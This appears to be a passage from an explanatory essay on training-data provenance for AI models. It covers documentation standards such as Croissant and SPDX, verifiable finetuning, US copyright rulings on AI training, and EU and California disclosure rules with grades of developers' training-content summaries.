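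Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in March 2024, has spread much further. It is a machine-readable file that describes a dataset's contents, licence and creators in a vocabulary that search engines already use. Hugging Face generates these files automatically, and the dataset sites Kaggle and OpenML support them. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring them for new datasets in its datasets track. This is close to the paper's suggestion that researchers make provenance a condition of publication. Hugging Face copies the licence from what the uploader typed, so Croissant doesn't supply the many licences that the 2023 audit found missing there.

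A third approach comes from software engineering, where companies keep a "bill of materials" that lists every component of a program. SPDX is a widely used format for such lists. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, the same month as the position paper, added fields for AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how 92 people took part in the SPDX working group over three years. They considered 103 candidate fields and required as few as possible, only six for datasets, so that busy teams would fill them in.

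The group's experience is the nearest thing to a trial of the consortium idea, and the results are mixed. At one multinational software company, such a record could supply every answer needed for the internal ethics and legal checklists. But when staff tried to build records for other organisations' models automatically, they could fill only 40% of the fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't present SPDX as the definitive answer, since a rival format, CycloneDX, also covers AI. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, report that adoption of these AI extensions "remains limited". They blame low awareness, immature tools, the work of keeping records up to date and competing formats.

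Their own system addresses verification by running the training itself, so the record doesn't depend on the developer's account. It computes hashes of the dataset and the finished model and signs the record. Anyone can later check whether a given file is the one the model trained on. To prevent cheating, the platform doesn't let users run their own code, and it supports only simple classification and regression models. It is a proof of concept and can't yet train the large generative models that the position paper is about.

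Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust whoever runs the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with three main steps.

1. The developer computes a hash of each part of the dataset, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one remains. Changing any item, or any licence recorded with it, would change this final hash.
2. The developer publishes the final hash as a commitment before training.
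3. During training, software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the model resulted from the declared procedure and the committed data without revealing the data.

Checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds, but producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds for each training step. For ten thousand steps in sequence, the proofs alone would take about two to three and a half days. The method also applies only to a kind of finetuning that needs little compute because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. It could suit a hospital or bank that has to prove what it added to a public model, but it doesn't cover pretraining, where most of the disputed material is used.

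| System | Any medium | Verifiable | Structured | Extensible | Attributable | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 19 corporations involved by 2024 |
| Croissant | Yes | File hashes only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Major dataset sites |
| SPDX 3.0 | Yes | Only with added signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Verifiable finetuning | Text so far | Yes, for which data the model used | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Research system |

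Developers can now choose among several structured, extensible formats, and the cryptographic systems can prove which files went into a small training run. But none of these can be used to check whether the licence on the flood photograph was correct.

### An archivist's objection

Emily Maemura, who studies archived web data at the University of Illinois, argues from archival theory that the position paper's idea of provenance is too narrow. Archivists have traditionally kept each creator's records together and in their original order, because the records explain one another. Merging datasets does the opposite. Archivists have also come to doubt that a record has only one creator. One of Maemura's examples is a fur trader's birchbark journal from 1802–03, whose provenance includes the Indigenous communities who already wrote on birchbark, the family that kept the journal and the editors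 who later published it.

Maemura argues that Longpre and colleagues treat provenance as objective evidence, a verifiable chain of custody, even though people's choices and circumstances shape what survives to be collected. This criticism is fair. Even a perfect lineage for the disaster pictures wouldn't show which flooded streets nobody photographed, and the paper's list of metadata has no entry for what the compilers left out.

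She also objects that the paper reduces creators to copyright holders. That is somewhat overstated, because Longpre and colleagues discuss communities that may not want to appear in facial-recognition data, and they ask for a record of the people who produced a dataset. But their consent entry covers only what creators agreed to, so it has no field for a refusal by someone who appears in the data, such as a man wading through the water in the flood photograph.

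Her third and most practical objection is that a standard can't replace trained people who interpret data and take responsibility for describing it, so she proposes a role for "data archivists". The evidence supports her. It took 43 authors to document fewer than 4,000 datasets, and an engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritize documentation".

In their impact statement, Longpre and colleagues concede that a standard which misses biases and limitations could give "a false sense of security" and encourage people to use unsuitable data. They also worry that a demanding standard favours large companies, and Maemura's remedy would add to this problem because large companies can hire archivists most easily. Six required fields take little effort to fill in, but they are easy to fill in badly. The paper's request for public money to build data libraries is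 probably the best solution, because a small developer could then use careful records without paying for all of the work.

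## Getting developers to disclose their data

The photographer can use a library of well-documented datasets to find out which collections include her flood picture, but not which models trained on them. Only the developers know that, and they have a reason to withhold it. In a US copyright case, the claimant has to show that the defendant copied the work, usually starting with evidence that the defendant had access to it. A published list of training data supplies much of that proof, which creates the perverse incentive that Longpre and colleagues describe.

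### Two ways to infringe

The position paper separates infringement in training from infringement in outputs. Training involves copying material that may belong both to individual creators and to whoever compiled the dataset. An output can infringe if it closely resembles a particular work. A court could therefore excuse a company for training on a picture and still hold it liable when the model reproduces that picture for a customer.

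US developers mostly defend training as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is much more likely to qualify.

Longpre and colleagues think that fair use may protect pretraining, since people rarely write web pages or take photographs for machines to learn from. They think it is unlikely to protect finetuning on datasets in breach of their licences. The makers of those datasets wrote them solely to train models, so a company that trains on them cannot claim a new purpose. The analysis covers only the United States, and they note that the EU and Singapore have different copyright exceptions.

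### What US courts have held since

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Both sides expected the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

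In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. The thirteen authors who sued therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they offered no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Unlike Alsup, Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training. He did leave open a separate claim that Meta had passed books on to other users while downloading them.

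The two judges thus disagreed about whether obtaining a copy counts as a separate use. On Alsup's view, a company can train freely on a book it bought but may owe thousands of dollars for the same book from a pirate site. A provenance record would therefore protect the first company but be evidence against the second. Sag (2026), a law professor, takes the other view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports OpenAI. He argues that how a company acquired its copies may affect market harm but isn't a separate use.

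On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, rejecting the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival legal search engine. The case doesn't involve generative AI, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) points out. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. They based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. The court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. It added that Ross could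 have written its questions from the opinions themselves, which are public, and that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying.

This reasoning supports the paper's view of finetuning data, because the court didn't accept that training gives copied material a new purpose when the resulting product serves the original one. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the lower court had gone further and held that harm to a potential market for AI training data is enough to count against fair use. But Westlaw's editors wrote their headnotes for lawyers, and Ross was building a direct competitor, so the case doesn't settle what happens when someone misuses a dataset made for training. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so a developer that buys annotated data needs its suppliers' records as well as its own.

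In the largest dispute, publishers who assert rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in November for a ruling on OpenAI's fair use defence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. Until higher courts decide, a developer can't know how much disclosing its data might cost.

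### The requests, and the safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask something of each group.

- Lawmakers should set and enforce minimum provenance standards for major developers, fund research and data libraries, and consider a safe harbour for organisations that disclose.
- Developers should publish the provenance of their training data. If they have compelling business reasons for confidentiality, they should at least publish aggregate statistics.
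- Creators and compilers should record their sources, how they processed the data and the uses to which they consent.
- Researchers should make disclosure of provenance a condition of publication.

The fallback for developers leaves out a lot of information. A statement that 8% of a model's images came from news sites would help someone who studies bias, but a photographer couldn't use it to find out whether her picture was included.

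The safe harbour is the only request that directly addresses the fear of lawsuits, and the paper explains it in one sentence. Companies would get legal protection if they gave "necessary information" about their datasets to regulators and the public. Longpre and colleagues don't specify how much information would be necessary or which claims the protection would block. A weak version would stop claimants from using the disclosure itself as evidence, but they would still know whom to sue and could demand the same records in court. A strong version would cap or remove damages. US law already has a safe harbour like this for websites, which can avoid damages for their users' uploads if they remove infringing material after a complaint.

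An invented example shows who would pay for a cap. Suppose a developer has trained on 100,000 pirated books and would owe $3,000 for each, or $300 million, if their authors sued and won. The chance of that is 10% if the developer keeps its data secret and 60% if it discloses the data.

| Choice | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 10% | $300 million | $30 million |
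| Disclosure, no safe harbour | 60% | $300 million | $180 million |
| Disclosure, damages capped at $500 a book | 60% | $50 million | $30 million |

A developer that cares only about money would disclose its data only if the cap were $500 or lower. At that level, authors as a group could expect no more than they would under secrecy, though they would be more likely to receive something. An author with a strong case would give up $2,500 a book. Lawmakers could set a higher cap if they also punished secrecy. For instance, a fine with an expected cost of $60 million would raise the cost of secrecy to $90 million, and the developer would accept a cap of $1,500. A safe harbour therefore works better alongside a duty to disclose than as a replacement for one. It should probably apply only to past training, because otherwise a company could pirate books and rely on the cap.

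The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, the two main disclosure laws discussed here, require disclosure without offering a safe harbour from copyright claims. Longpre and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent for incentives, but its transparency rules for social media platforms also rely mainly on obligations and fines.

### The European summary of training content

The position paper predicted that the AI Act would require a summary of copyright-protected training data. The final Act requires a summary of all content used to train a general-purpose model. On 24 July 2025, the European Commission published a form for these summaries, which it calls a "common minimal baseline" in *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

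The form has three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. A provider that crawled websites has to name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. Providers can give the size of their data in broad ranges.

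The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. During the year without enforcement, the large companies published very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) shows that OpenAI described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and trainers.

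In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz designed a way to grade the summaries. They broke the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives more weight to important ones. The scores produce a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which combines accessibility and ease of understanding. By January 2026, they had found only five documents to assess, and none were from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), they argued that if small teams could fill in the form, well-funded companies could too.

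The start of enforcement clearly led to more public summaries. By 7 August, the researchers' group, AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 and judged that 20 were missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August, the group could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

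The rise in missing summaries doesn't necessarily mean that compliance got worse. Companies released more models, and the group had said in August that it would start counting some related models separately, each needing its own summary. Its judgements are also preliminary. The December list includes 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. One of the OpenAI models is GPT-5.6 Sol, though the related GPT-5.6 Luna does have a summary.

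The grades below are from the December page.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
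| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

Small open developers did far better than the large laboratories, which shows that the form isn't too hard to fill in, though disclosure may be harder for some developers than for others. Those that build openly from public datasets have little left to reveal. Bria AI, which earned a B+ and an A+ for an image generator, says it uses only licensed data, and the form asks relatively little about such data. NVIDIA's grades suggest that a very large company can do slightly better than its peers.

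A second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading independently, so their lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that the grades are reliable. More importantly, the evaluators can't see the training data, so a provider can get a high grade by filling in the form well even if its answers are false.

The most common gaps are in the information creators need most. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't specify which version. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and site owners need those names to block them. Others used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear what the company did.

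The missing version matters because Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages in each crawl. If a developer named the version, the photographer could look up her page and learn whether it was in the archive the developer started from. The list of domains would help her less, because if a developer crawled a million domains, the list would include only 100,000 of them, and a photographer's personal site would probably not be on it. The newspaper's storage company might be listed, but from that she would learn only that the developer had taken something from a server shared by thousands of customers.

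The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for complaints. The AI Accountability Lab's December page, citing the news site Euractiv, describes an investigation into the summaries as still under way. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could outweigh what a company would lose by disclosing its data. Whether they do depends on how much detail the AI Office accepts, because companies have no legal reason to aim higher than a C grade if that is enough.

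### Disclosure in the United States

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It lists 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. OpenAI and Anthropic covered all 12 in their first filings without naming any datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Both wrote that their data may include copyrighted works. These filings may well satisfy the statute, because it allows estimates and general descriptions and doesn't define how much detail is enough.

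xAI objected even to this and sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

The main federal evidence Longpre and colleagues cited that the United States was moving towards transparency was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation was a modest loss for data disclosure, because by the paper's own account the order only encouraged agencies to emphasise transparency.

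Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled the gap. Developers averaged 37 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academics including Longpre, in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40. The researchers had revised their criteria, which may explain part of the fall, but they named training data among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. IBM had the highest score, 95, yet four of its Granite models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of models missing the summaries that the law requires.

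### The case for secrecy

Developers argue that how they choose, mix and process data is a core part of their intellectual capital, and that detailed disclosure would let competitors copy their methods. Open Future replies that all the major companies pretrain on everything they can get, so their lists of domains would look nearly identical. A court filing by Anthropic supports this. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that training a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text.

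That is a good answer to objections to the European form, which doesn't require developers to disclose a recipe. It is a less convincing answer to objections to the full record that the position paper proposes, which would cover lineage and processing for every dataset. Two companies could train very different models from the same crawl because one filtered it better. A sensible rule would require companies to disclose their sources but let them keep their filters and proportions confidential.

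Security is a narrower concern. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains that appear in a published list of image links and replace the pictures. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of some popular datasets. That attack affects people who download the images after the replacement, so a summary published after training doesn't let anyone change what the model has already learned. It could still show attackers which sites a developer is likely to crawl again. Secrecy can also harm security, since outsiders found the abuse images in LAION-5B only because the list was public.

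The argument from liability is harder to answer, because disclosure does make lawsuits more likely. But it is a weak argument for a legal right to secrecy. Companies have to publish accounts that may help their creditors sue them, and the harm a developer fears comes mostly from what it copied. Secrecy also protects developers more from small rights holders than from large ones. Large publishers can use a lawsuit to force a company to hand over its records, and three authors with good lawyers won a settlement for hundreds of thousands of books, but a photographer with one picture can't afford to sue just to find out whether she has a case.
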